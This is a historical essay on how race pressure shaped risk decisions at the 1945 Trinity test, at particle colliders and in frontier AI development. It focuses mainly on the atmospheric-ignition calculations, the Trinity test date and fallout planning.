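# How race pressure shaped risk decisions at the Trinity test, at particle colliders and in frontier AI

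## Three decisions and what counts as race pressure

In a few scientific projects, at least some of the people involved have thought the work might destroy the world. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a historical survey from late 2023, lists five: the first atomic bomb, recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, a heavy-ion collider in 1999, radio messages to extraterrestrials, and advanced artificial intelligence. The bomb, the collider and AI are the most useful for studying how competition affects judgements about risk. The bomb's builders thought they were racing a wartime enemy, the collider physicists had almost no competition, and AI developers compete with one another and, many of them say, with China.

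The Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, was the first explosion of an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it. His memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb* (2025), dates the planning to the spring of 1944, when he and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer settled on a test. The gravest fear was atmospheric ignition, meaning that the explosion might start a self-spreading fusion reaction in the air, which nobody would survive. Fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion carries up and drops downwind, was a smaller but much more likely danger. The rival was Germany, although it had surrendered by the morning of the test. According to Polborn (2025), the leaders of the American and German programmes faced the same dilemma in 1942, because a working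 bomb would probably decide the war but leading physicists on both sides worried about ignition. Some people already saw the Soviet Union as a rival too. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat remembers Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

A particle collider drives beams of particles into each other at close to the speed of light. In 1999, a year before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was due to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), press reports suggested that the machine might create a miniature black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists gave more attention to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert the ordinary matter around them. The laboratory's director convened a committee of physicists to assess the danger, and RHIC started on schedule in 2000. Similar fears returned in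 2008 with a bigger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Nobody feared what a competitor might do with a collider. The closest thing to a rival was another laboratory seeking the same discoveries. CERN was the obvious candidate, and it published one of the papers that judged RHIC safe.

With AI, the decision is whether to train or release a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. The fears range from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon to a system that outthinks people, pursues goals its makers never intended and escapes their control. The company that builds the model mostly decides for itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major developers assess new models before deployment to see whether they need extra safeguards. Each follows its own safety framework,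 a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. The rivals are other companies and, at the government level, China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes an American narrative in which the United States and China are already racing. In 2026, however, some developers paused training or withheld models while their competitors kept working.

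| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1942 | Physicists in the American and German bomb programmes worry about atmospheric ignition |
| Spring 1944 | Groves and Oppenheimer begin planning the Trinity test |
| 8 May 1945 | The war in Europe ends |
| 16 July 1945 | The Manhattan Project fires the Trinity test |
| 1999 | Brookhaven's director convenes a committee on the risks of RHIC |
| 2000 | RHIC starts |
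| 2008 | The LHC starts |
| 2023 | An open letter calls for a moratorium on frontier AI development; none follows |
| 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, unable to rule out dangerous weapons knowledge |
| 2026 | Some AI developers pause training or withhold models |

### Race pressure among other reasons to go ahead

Race pressure is pressure to act sooner, or with fewer precautions, because of a belief that a rival may reach the same goal first. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* describes its commercial form, in which each of several projects building advanced AI has an incentive to develop capabilities before its competitors do.

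The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known term, "race dynamic", includes the bad outcome in its definition. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to his book, describes a race dynamic as a situation in which all sides sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Race pressure is only a push on one decision-maker, who may resist it. The guide also points out that even a ruthless competitor gets some benefit from precautions, since whoever wins the race has to live in the world that is left. Competition might therefore drive precautions below the level everyone would prefer without driving them to zero. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher whose comments the guide includes, doubts that safety and winning trade off even that neatly. He suggests that customers may reward careful firms and that work on safety may sometimes make a system more useful. Whether race pressure reduces caution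 therefore has to be determined case by case.

Race pressure also has to be separated from the other reasons people had for going ahead, nearly all of which were present at Trinity. One was the money already spent. The historian Andrew Rotter describes the physicist Leo Szilard's visit on 28 May 1945 to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. The project had cost $2 billion, and Byrnes thought Congress would be dismayed if the bomb were not used against Japan. He was talking about use rather than testing, but an untested bomb would have been at least as hard to justify to Congress. Another reason was a deadline. According to the Nuclear Museum, President Truman postponed the Potsdam conference until mid-July in the hope that the project could prove the bomb by then. A third was the wish to end the war. In a note held by the Truman Library about a meeting on 18 June 1945, Truman recalls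 hearing that the test might come within thirty days and suggesting that Japan then get a chance to surrender.

Careers and scientific ambition mattered too. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944, once it was evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He later explained why colleagues who had joined out of fear of Germany stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would come true. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He adds that scientists with such scruples were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide. This is one man's recollection, published four decades later, and CERN Courier calls the circumstances of his own departure far more complicated than the usual story. Even so, none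 of the motives he lists depends on a rival being close.

That suggests a rough test. If the people in charge learned for certain that no competitor was close, race pressure should disappear, while pressure from an obligation to Congress, a conference date or curiosity would remain. By this test, much of the momentum behind the bomb in 1945 was not race pressure. *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026), a history of the project, finds it clear that the programme would have continued even if Germany had been defeated before the bomb was ready. The test is harder to apply to Potsdam, where Truman wanted a stronger position in dealing with a future adversary but was not afraid that Stalin would have the bomb first. It is harder still to apply to a company. A developer may hurry a model out because its investors want revenue or because it expects a competitor's model next week. Only the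 second is race pressure, but the two releases may look identical from outside.

### How carefully, and how readily

Two questions apply to every case: how carefully people assessed the risk, and how readily they gave the go-ahead to run the test, start the machine, or train or release the model. Careful assessment and cautious decisions don't always go together. A laboratory might study a danger for years and then proceed with a thin safety margin, or it might stop at once because of a rumour.

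We can judge how careful a risk assessment was by how much time the assessors took, how independent they were, whether outside critics could see and attack the reasoning, and whether anybody answered the criticism before the go-ahead. The physicist Adrian Kent asked for something similar in 2000, in a critique of the RHIC safety papers that AI Impacts quotes. He wanted acceptable bounds on catastrophic risk to be agreed in advance and seriously researched well before any risky experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. RHIC did poorly on timing, since its risk assessments came out only a year before the collider started and, as far as AI Impacts can tell, only because of unexpected press attention.

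Judging a technical project by whether and when it answered its critics needs some defence, because outside critics often know less than the people inside. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, worried in 1946 that an underwater atomic explosion might ignite the water. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog records that he admitted his ignorance of nuclear physics but thought the argument for running even the slightest such risk looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. A critic like Bridgman can be wrong about the physics and still be right that nobody has properly made the case.

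Four questions also measure readiness to proceed: whether anyone set a stopping condition beforehand, who had the power to say no, what would have been lost by delaying, and whether bad news ever changed the date.

The only documented attempt to set a stopping condition for atmospheric ignition comes from the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the bomb project, had told her he would have stopped if the odds of catastrophe exceeded about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, flatly denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability. Compton's figure was reported fourteen years after the test, so it is poor evidence that a limit constrained anyone at the time. AI has no agreed threshold. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governance efforts never settled what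 level of risk is tolerable, and that this failure has let promoters of AI substitute arms-race logic for a threshold. By contrast, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sketches a hypothetical American government project with risk thresholds that halt development, a board with binding authority, and a team that monitors risk separately from the people managing it.

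A rival can legitimately affect a risk decision by making delay more harmful. The Hastings Center's *Oppenheimer's Nuclear Value Judgment Wasn't the First* describes what the Trinity scientists had to weigh: a low probability of error, the immense harm an error would cause, and the suspicion that Germany was on course for its own bomb. If such a suspicion is well founded, waiting is also dangerous, and proceeding quickly may be prudent. A high readiness to proceed therefore doesn't prove recklessness, but it does make the quality of the information about the rival part of the safety case.

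### Rivals who exist, rivals wrongly believed in, and rivals cited afterwards

Information about rivals is often bad. Germany did have an atomic project, and *Work on the Manhattan Project, Subsequent Events, and Little Known Facts* (2009), a participant's memoir, recalls that it caused great urgency in Chicago, all the more because Werner Heisenberg led it. Yet *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of the wartime reactor programmes, puts the Germans behind by orders of magnitude by late 1942 in funding, personnel, priority and official support. For most of the war, then, Germany belongs among the rivals wrongly believed to exist, although the mistake was about how close it was, not whether it had a project.

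Race pressure comes from believing that a competitor exists, so the person deciding feels as much of it at the time whether the competitor is real or imaginary. Better intelligence could have relieved the fear of a German bomb, but it can't eliminate a competent competitor, and frontier AI companies plainly have such competitors in one another.

It is a different case when a decision-maker chooses for money, ambition or some other reason and cites a rival only afterwards, as justification. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AGI "Manhattan Project" (AGI is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, but that is the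 official's opinion, and Transformer grants that some people who make such claims about China believe them. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that some believe what they say while others may be inflating the threat.

Motives of this kind rarely leave a clear record, but it is possible to check whether the rival came up in deliberations before the decision or only in its defence, and whether the decision-maker's other behaviour fits the motive. Rendall and colleagues observe, for instance, that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which is odd for a government convinced that it is in a race with China. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold, which would make the rivalry real even if it began as a talking point.

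### What three cases cannot separate

Even with perfect records, comparing these three cases could not isolate the effect of race pressure, because they differ in so many other ways. Three of those differences are serious enough to confound almost any comparison.

The most obvious is secrecy. *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* recounts that Groves divided the research staff so strictly that even the British team never had a complete picture of the project, and the public heard nothing of atmospheric ignition for years. The collider physicists published their arguments, while AI companies publish their safety frameworks but keep much else private. If the bomb project had fewer outside critics than RHIC, secrecy explains that without the race with Germany. But racing can cause secrecy. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to promote it, and wartime rivalry was the main reason for it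 at Los Alamos, so setting secrecy aside would also exclude part of the effect of race pressure.

The risks also differ in how well they can be calculated. Physicists could assess atmospheric ignition with theory and calculation, and for colliders they also had evidence from cosmic rays, which have bombarded the Moon for ages without destroying it. AI Impacts notes that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the chance of extinction. In a survey it cites, the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Thin assessments of AI risk may therefore be due as much to an immature science as to haste.

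Some of these decisions are made once, while others recur. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, an online thought experiment about Trinity, stipulates that surviving a single atmospheric test settles the question for good. Bridgman's letter shows that, in reality, a new setting could reopen it. For colliders, the question returns with each more powerful machine, and for AI it recurs constantly. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, a measure of training computation that accounts for better algorithms, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's called for them at every fourfold and sixfold increase, respectively. Repetition lets a developer learn from earlier models, but a run of harmless releases is weak evidence about a model with abilities that none of the earlier ones had. Repetition also gives competitors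 many more occasions to influence the decision.

Changes within a single case are better evidence than contrasts between cases, because more stays fixed. Germany's surrender removed the original rival while the bomb, the laboratory and the physics stayed the same, although by then the Potsdam conference had given the project a new reason to hurry. When an AI developer stops a training run while its competitors carry on, the comparison is reversed, because the rivals remain and something else has changed the decision.

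## The atmospheric ignition question under fear of a German bomb, 1942–1946

The fear of atmospheric ignition began with an idea for a bigger bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium or plutonium, while the Sun gets its energy from fusion, the joining of light ones. Early in 1942, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller thought of using a fission bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official record of the Los Alamos laboratory, describes Teller's first rough calculation. It overstated how easily fusion would proceed because it left out radiation, which drains energy from matter faster as the temperature rises. The calculation implied that a fission bomb would ignite both the deuterium and the light elements in the Earth's crust.

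In late June Oppenheimer, who had just taken charge of the work on bomb design, met eight other physicists at Berkeley, among them Teller, Bethe and Emil Konopinski. They had come to plan the fission bomb but spent much of the meeting on Teller's fusion weapon, the "Super". *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere to this meeting. Teller worried that nitrogen nuclei in the heated air might fuse with one another, or with hydrogen from water vapour.

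Oppenheimer took the possibility seriously enough to travel halfway across the country by train to discuss it with Arthur Compton at Compton's lakeside holiday home in Michigan. Compton was a sensible choice because his Chicago laboratory had overall responsibility for the physics of the bomb, and Wiescher and Langanke call him the leading expert on how very hot atmospheres cool. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943 and says Oppenheimer left from Los Alamos, but the summer of 1942 fits better, since he came straight from the Berkeley discussions.

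### Compton's principle and the decision to continue

Compton later said that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. Yet he and Oppenheimer decided to go on. According to Nautilus, they felt they had no option because German scientists were likely working on their own bomb, and they resolved to measure the risk while the work continued.

The principle and the decision can be reconciled. In 1942 the project consisted of theory, small experiments and plans for factories, none of which could ignite the atmosphere. The danger would arise only when somebody fired a bomb, which was three years away. Fear of Germany was a good reason to keep building in the meantime, and it did not yet require anyone to accept the risk. But it put off the hard choice until the project had far more money and effort behind it.

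Pearl Buck, whose article is the source for Compton's limit of three in a million, also wrote that the calculated risk was slightly below it. Nautilus questions how much of her interview with Compton took place, because many of her quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and Bethe thought that she had completely misunderstood Compton. The surviving calculations compare energy gained with energy lost and do not produce a probability to compare with such a limit.

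In a 1982 interview, Bethe said he had not believed in ignition "from the first minute" and would not have bothered to travel to Michigan. He had looked at Teller's calculation and found unjustified assumptions in it. His memory of his own confidence may be unreliable after forty years, but the outline of his account is credible because Hawkins and colleagues independently report that Teller's early work contained a large error, the omission of radiation. They also report that by the summer of 1942 physicists understood energy transfer well enough to argue that a Super was possible in principle, so the physicists at the meeting that spread the alarm already knew most of the physics needed to answer it.

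Germany had a similar scare the same year. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the memoir of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who asked Heisenberg whether a fission reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty. Heisenberg gave no final answer. Speer recalled that Hitler "was plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star, though Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

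Speer, who was not a physicist, published this account in 1970, nearly three decades later. He also describes a different danger, a fission reaction that fails to stop rather than nitrogen fusing in the air. According to Nautilus, the German project lost momentum because its scientists doubted that they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, so the slowdown should not be attributed to caution. Because the German government did not expect to have a bomb, it never had to decide whether firing one was safe. The case shows that both sides could have this worry, but reveals little about how either would have weighed it against losing the war.

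### The checks made before Trinity

The best account of what the Los Alamos project did about ignition before the test is the first volume of its official history, which the philosopher David Hawkins wrote in 1946 and 1947. He reports that "in the early period of the project the most careful attention" went to the possibility of a fusion reaction in the atmosphere or the crust. The passage is part of a review of what the staff knew at the laboratory's opening conferences in April 1943, which suggests that somebody had done the essential calculation by about then. Hawkins does not give an exact date or say who did it.

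Other sources give names but not dates. Carr (2021), a historian at Los Alamos, credits Bethe and later Konopinski in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*. A Physics Forums user, undefined314, copied out part of a transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalls that Teller put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos, and that Konopinski and a colleague, whose name is inaudible, put the question "really at rest". This is a forum copy of a recollection nearly fifty years old, and the papers Bethe mentions may date from after the test, but the account agrees with Carr. Most likely, Bethe found the faults in 1942, the project had a basic calculation by about the time Los Alamos opened, and Konopinski later worked the problem through more thoroughly. All the people named worked for the project.

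Carr reproduces a list of questions that Oppenheimer wrote on the back of a letter in March 1943. In one entry, he asked about the chances of starting thermonuclear reactions (fusion driven by heat) and what this would do. The entry seems to be about building the Super rather than a sign of continuing doubt about atmospheric ignition, because it also covers development problems and an estimate of time.

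The early check was deliberately pessimistic. It took nitrogen reacting with nitrogen to be the easiest reaction to start. It assumed that only the most energetic of the possible reactions would happen, and that nuclei would react as readily as theory allowed. Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. At about 35 billion degrees (three million electron volts), the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That is 100 times the temperature at which deuterium starts to fuse, and more than 100 times the temperature of a fission bomb.

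Hawkins and colleagues conclude that "science and common sense" ruled ignition out. The common-sense argument was partly that matter in the observable universe is generally stable, which would be odd if it were easy to ignite. They acknowledge that exploding stars are an exception. Astronomers knew almost nothing about why stars explode, although most believed that the energy came from gravity rather than nuclear reactions.

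Hours before the Trinity test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Groves was annoyed at first but later decided that the talk had eased the tension at the base camp. Inside Science, drawing on a later interview with Bethe, reports that the physicists had by then established that ignition was impossible. Fermi's joke is poor evidence against that, though people often retell it as proof that the scientists didn't know what would happen. That week they were mostly unsure whether the bomb would fail, and Carr records that the physicist Norman Ramsey supposedly bet on a yield of zero.

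### Energy gained against energy lost

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a classified report in 1946, the year after the test, so nobody could have consulted it beforehand. The early check rested on the same comparison, however. Popular accounts sometimes date the report earlier, and Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) places it about six months before Trinity.

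A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each region it enters produces more energy than it loses. The three authors therefore calculated the rates of energy production and loss at every temperature. Wherever they were unsure of a number, they used the value that made ignition more likely.

They began with the gain. Nitrogen was the reaction to fear because the other common nuclei in air, such as oxygen, are much more stable. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, their parts can rearrange into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle. This releases 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), more than the other likely outcomes, and the authors assumed that every reaction released that much. How often reactions happen depends on the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen, so they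 set it at roughly the physical size of the nuclei, two barns, where a barn is 10⁻²⁴ of a square centimetre. In one version of the calculation the cross section kept this value at all energies. In the other it shrank at low energies, as it should, because nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other. The energy gained per second, for each nitrogen nucleus, is then:

G = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. The term ⟨σv⟩ is the cross section multiplied by the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, averaged over the speeds found at a given temperature. Q is the energy released by each reaction, 17.7 MeV, and the factor of one half is there because each reaction uses two nuclei.

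The hot region loses energy through its electrons. Fast particles from a reaction share their energy with the nuclei around them and, more slowly, with electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays, which carry energy out of the hot region because air is transparent to them. The electrons therefore stay cooler than the nuclei, at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it. The loss, L, is the rate at which they radiate at that temperature, which had to be calculated for each temperature of the nuclei. The "safety factor" is the ratio of loss to gain, L/G. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

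A real fireball is not transparent. Wiescher and Langanke note that Trinity's was opaque 16 milliseconds after detonation and held its heat in. But according to the 1946 report, even if a hot region were large enough to trap its own radiation, filling it with radiation at the required temperature would take many orders of magnitude more energy than the reactions could produce.

The safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, even with the constant cross section, but it fell as the temperature rose, which the paper called "disquieting". Near 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, it was about 1.6, a small margin when an error could mean the end of the world. The remaining protection was that no bomb could heat enough air to anything like that temperature. An alpha particle from the reaction would travel about 57 metres through air, so a hot region much smaller than that would lose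 its energy to the cold air outside. By the paper's figures, heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material, and at most about 1 per cent of a bomb's energy could heat the air in this way. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, according to Carr.

A large enough volume of hot air would also have worked against the reaction, because the escaping light would collide with fast electrons, gain energy from them (a process called Compton scattering) and carry off still more heat. The report's abstract concludes that this would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with bombs far bigger than any then under consideration. The report also considers steam, since intense heat over an ocean would fill the air with hydrogen, and finds no reaction that would add much to the energy gain.

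They were more cautious in their closing paragraphs than in the abstract. They thought it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but left open a remote chance that burning might sustain itself in some less simple way. They warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations", they called further work highly desirable.

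### How firmly had anyone excluded it?

In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear of atmospheric ignition in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, citing Buck's figure of three in a million. Bethe, who had always considered the question settled, replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but "simply impossible". Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reached the same conclusion when the government asked him to reassess the risk. His letter, quoted by Inside Science, cites "extremely conservative calculations" covering both the air and the sea, and weapons of unrealistically high yield. Carr also writes that Bethe and Konopinski's wartime work demonstrated that ignition could not happen.

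Wiescher and Langanke argue that in 1945 ignition "could not be deemed impossible", because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. They accept that Bethe's estimates showed the expected temperature and pressure to be too low for ignition. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee made the missing measurements in the early 1950s, using an accelerator it had built for the purpose, and found that fusion was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

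That result supports Bethe more than it supports the objection. The project had used what it took to be the maximum cross section, so an accurate measurement could be expected to widen the safety margin. Trinity would have been dangerous only if that assumed maximum had been too low by an enormous factor. The shortfall was sixtyfold at a temperature more than 100 times that of a fission bomb, and the margin grows as the temperature falls.

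Work on the Super before the test also suggested that the atmosphere would not ignite. Deuterium fuses at far lower temperatures than nitrogen because its nuclei repel each other much less. In February 1944 the laboratory's governing board heard that even pure deuterium might be difficult to ignite because it would lose energy too quickly, and Teller's own group later confirmed the difficulty. If physicists trying to start a fusion reaction could not see how to do so in the best available fuel, an accidental one in ordinary air was hardly plausible.

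The missing measurements were still a weakness. When a Los Alamos group measured the reaction between deuterium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, at low energies during the war, the cross section was far larger than physicists had extrapolated from higher energies. The ignition calculation relied on a theoretical ceiling rather than an extrapolation, so it was better protected against that kind of surprise. But the ceiling was still theory, and it came from the same small group of people.

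Much of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing the 1945 bomb from bombs in general. For the Trinity device, "impossible" is a fair description of the physics. The reservations in the 1946 report concern any temperature and any future weapon, and they seemed more pressing as weapons grew. Wiescher and Langanke report that the fear lasted throughout the American testing programme, as explosions went from about 20 kilotons of TNT at Trinity to many megatons, and that the 50-megaton Soviet test of 1961 finally showed by experiment that even a bomb of that size was too small to ignite the atmosphere. No safety factor can account for the chance that the argument itself contains a mistake, and Teller's first calculation contained a serious one. The usual remedy is review by people with no stake in the answer. The atomic bomb project had no such review, which Adrian Kent later asked for in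 the collider debate.

### What fear of Germany did to the assessment

Race pressure arguably weakened the work. Los Alamos expected to wait about two years for enough uranium and plutonium to make a bomb, and Hawkins and colleagues write that after that "every month's delay had to be counted as a loss to the war". The laboratory therefore judged information by whether it could affect urgent decisions. Teams in Chicago and at Purdue University measured the fusion of deuterium and tritium, which might lead to a weapon, but nobody made such measurements for nitrogen. Yet Compton remembered agreeing with Oppenheimer in 1942 that further experiments were needed to confirm that a runaway reaction could not happen. The project fired its bomb three years later, relying on calculation without data on the reaction that mattered most.

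The delay after the war makes urgency a less convincing explanation for the lack of an accelerator measurement on nitrogen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had asked in writing for further work, but physicists did not make the measurement until the early 1950s, when the United States was preparing far larger explosions. If haste alone had prevented it, they should have made it soon after the war. They probably left it undone during the war because they already thought the answer was clear. The calculation needed only a few theorists, who had three years, and the surviving accounts do not describe anyone cutting it short to meet a deadline.

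Rivalry may have improved the physics slightly. In September 1943 Teller argued for more work on the Super, and slight evidence that German interest in deuterium might be aimed at a similar bomb strengthened his case. Bethe disliked the idea of the weapon but, according to Nautilus, worked on it because he assumed that German scientists would think of it too. Anyone who wanted to build a Super had to understand how hot matter loses energy, and the answer to the ignition question depended on the same physics. The effort stayed small because the fission bomb came first. Fear of Germany would have conflicted with the need for a sound answer if the check had required stopping work, but here it did not.

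Secrecy limited the assessment more. Scientists inside Los Alamos had insisted on talking freely to one another, and their open argument exposed Teller's mistake, but they had nobody outside the project to argue with. Even in the 1950s, Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists measuring nitrogen fusion at Oak Ridge, was not told directly why anyone wanted the data. The 1946 report stayed classified until the 1970s (Nautilus gives 1973, Wiescher and Langanke 1979). Dudley and Bethe's public argument about ignition came thirty years after the test.

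None of this made the answer wrong, but the public had to trust the people who had built the bomb about it. The secrecy came largely from the war, so fear of Germany did affect how careful the assessment was, mostly by limiting who could see the argument rather than by hurrying the people who made it.

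## Firing the Trinity test after Germany's defeat

Germany gave up on a full-scale bomb effort in June 1942 and surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test, though people often remember the test as the finish of a race against Hitler. Speer and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the labour and raw materials. That same summer, Oppenheimer and Compton carried on because they thought German scientists were probably building one. Most of the American effort came after Germany gave up, when the US Army had not yet taken over the American project. *Project Trinity, 1945-1946* (Maag and Rohrer, 1996) dates the Army's Manhattan Engineer District to September 1942.

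The mistake was understandable, because Germany had stopped selling uranium ore from occupied Czechoslovakia in 1939, which seemed to confirm exiled scientists' warnings. The Allies had no firm evidence to the contrary until their armies returned to the continent. The Alsos mission, an intelligence unit that Groves had helped set up, followed the armies and in November 1944 seized papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. Germany surrendered the following May. Carr notes that the news came about nine hours before the dress rehearsal for Trinity, in which the team detonated roughly 100 tons of conventional explosive in the desert.

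### Why the work went on

Rotblat left Los Alamos once he knew that Germany was no longer in the race to build a bomb, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist to do so. His colleagues stayed out of curiosity, worry about their careers and hope of ending the war with Japan, and these motives remained after Germany's defeat.

By then, the military case for a test also depended on the war with Japan. Los Alamos had two bomb designs. The uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium down a gun barrel into another, and the laboratory trusted the design enough never to test a complete one. But it used scarce uranium so inefficiently that the United States could have made only a few. Plutonium was easier to produce in quantity, but in a gun it would start to explode before the pieces had come together. It needed implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium sphere from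 all sides at once. As Carr explains, the United States could threaten Japan with a series of bombs only if implosion worked, and few at the laboratory would trust it in combat untested. Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist who directed the test, added that a dud over enemy territory would ruin the surprise and might give the enemy the plutonium.

In July 1945 about seventy scientists on the project signed a petition, organised by Szilard, in which they recalled that they had begun the work for fear of a German bomb. They asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless it had first refused to surrender, but they did not ask him to cancel the test.

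### How the date became 16 July

Truman was due to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, outside Berlin, in mid-July. In the memoir that Isegoria excerpts, Groves explains why he was "extremely anxious" to keep to the test schedule, and none of his reasons involved a competitor who might build a bomb first. A successful test would affect the timing and wording of the ultimatum that the Allies meant to send Japan from Potsdam. He also thought that each day's delay might lengthen the war by a day. A delay wouldn't slow bomb production, but a late ultimatum would mean a late Japanese response, and the atomic attack had to allow time for that response. Finally, the longer the wiring sat in damp air, the more likely it was to short-circuit.

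The date had already slipped more than once. The laboratory first aimed for 4 July, and in mid-June Oppenheimer named 13 July as the earliest possible day. Groves asked for the 14th, so that the result would be known when the Potsdam conference opened, while the test team held out for the 17th. According to *The Trinity Test*, a draft history from the CDC, the American public health agency, the committee coordinating the work chose 16 July at a review on 30 June to allow time for vital extra experiments. Bainbridge, in *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test*, recalls that each division leader at that meeting gave the earliest date his work could be ready. A week later Oppenheimer told Groves that parts of the bomb would not be ready before the 16th. Technical work therefore determined the earliest possible date, within a deadline set by the conference.

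The weather would have been a good reason to wait if not for the conference. The cameras needed clear air and the observation planes needed safe flying conditions, but Groves lists fallout first among his reasons for caring about the forecast. Rain could wash debris from the cloud onto a small area, and the wrong wind could carry it over a town. In June, Jack Hubbard, the chief meteorologist, had forecast that conditions would be best between 18 and 21 July and second best between 12 and 14 July. CNM's *Testing the Bomb* credits him with correctly picking the day for the May rehearsal, so there was some reason to trust his forecast. The 16th fell between those two periods, and he expected thunderstorms.

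The organisers kept the test on 16 July because Truman needed the result, although the forecast was better for the 18th and 19th. Hubbard, the forecaster, agreed that they could fire, even if conditions would not suit every experiment. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Day of the Test*, Jim Eckles says instead that Hubbard thought the 16th looked like a good day, but that is hard to reconcile with the June forecast.

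In hindsight, the two- or three-day delay that the forecast called for would probably have done little harm. The test certainly helped Truman. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* quotes Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, who found him "tremendously pepped up" by Groves's written report, and describes Truman refusing Stalin's new demands in Turkey and the Mediterranean. But Truman did not have that report until 21 July, five days after the explosion, and the Allies did not issue their ultimatum until the 26th. With the same lag, a report on a test held on the 18th or 19th would still have arrived before the ultimatum. Groves could not have known how the talks would go, however, and a postponed test might have met worse weather or a wiring fault.

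### Planning for fallout

The project chose the test site before anyone at Los Alamos took fallout seriously. Groves made the final choice in late August 1944. The scientists had asked for flat ground, clear skies and enough distance from towns, but they also wanted the site close to Los Alamos. Groves wanted land with no Native American residents, chiefly to avoid dealing with Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior. He writes that fallout received no attention until about six months before the test, when the Los Alamos scientist Joseph Hirschfelder suggested it might be a real problem. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* gives the same date but relies on Groves for it.

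People on the project had considered contamination before then, but mostly from a failed test. The project ordered a 214-ton steel vessel, nicknamed Jumbo, to hold the plutonium if the conventional explosives went off without causing a nuclear explosion. By the spring of 1945 the scientists were more confident of success, and they did not use Jumbo.

The team got its first measurements from the May rehearsal, for which it had dissolved a slug of irradiated reactor fuel and run the liquid through tubing among the boxes of explosive. Smaller experiments had suggested that 10 per cent of the radioactivity would stay in the soil nearby. Only 2 per cent did, because the bigger blast produced a stronger updraught than expected. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, was not alarmed, because he thought the cloud had risen and thinned out so much that little of it would have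 reached the ground.

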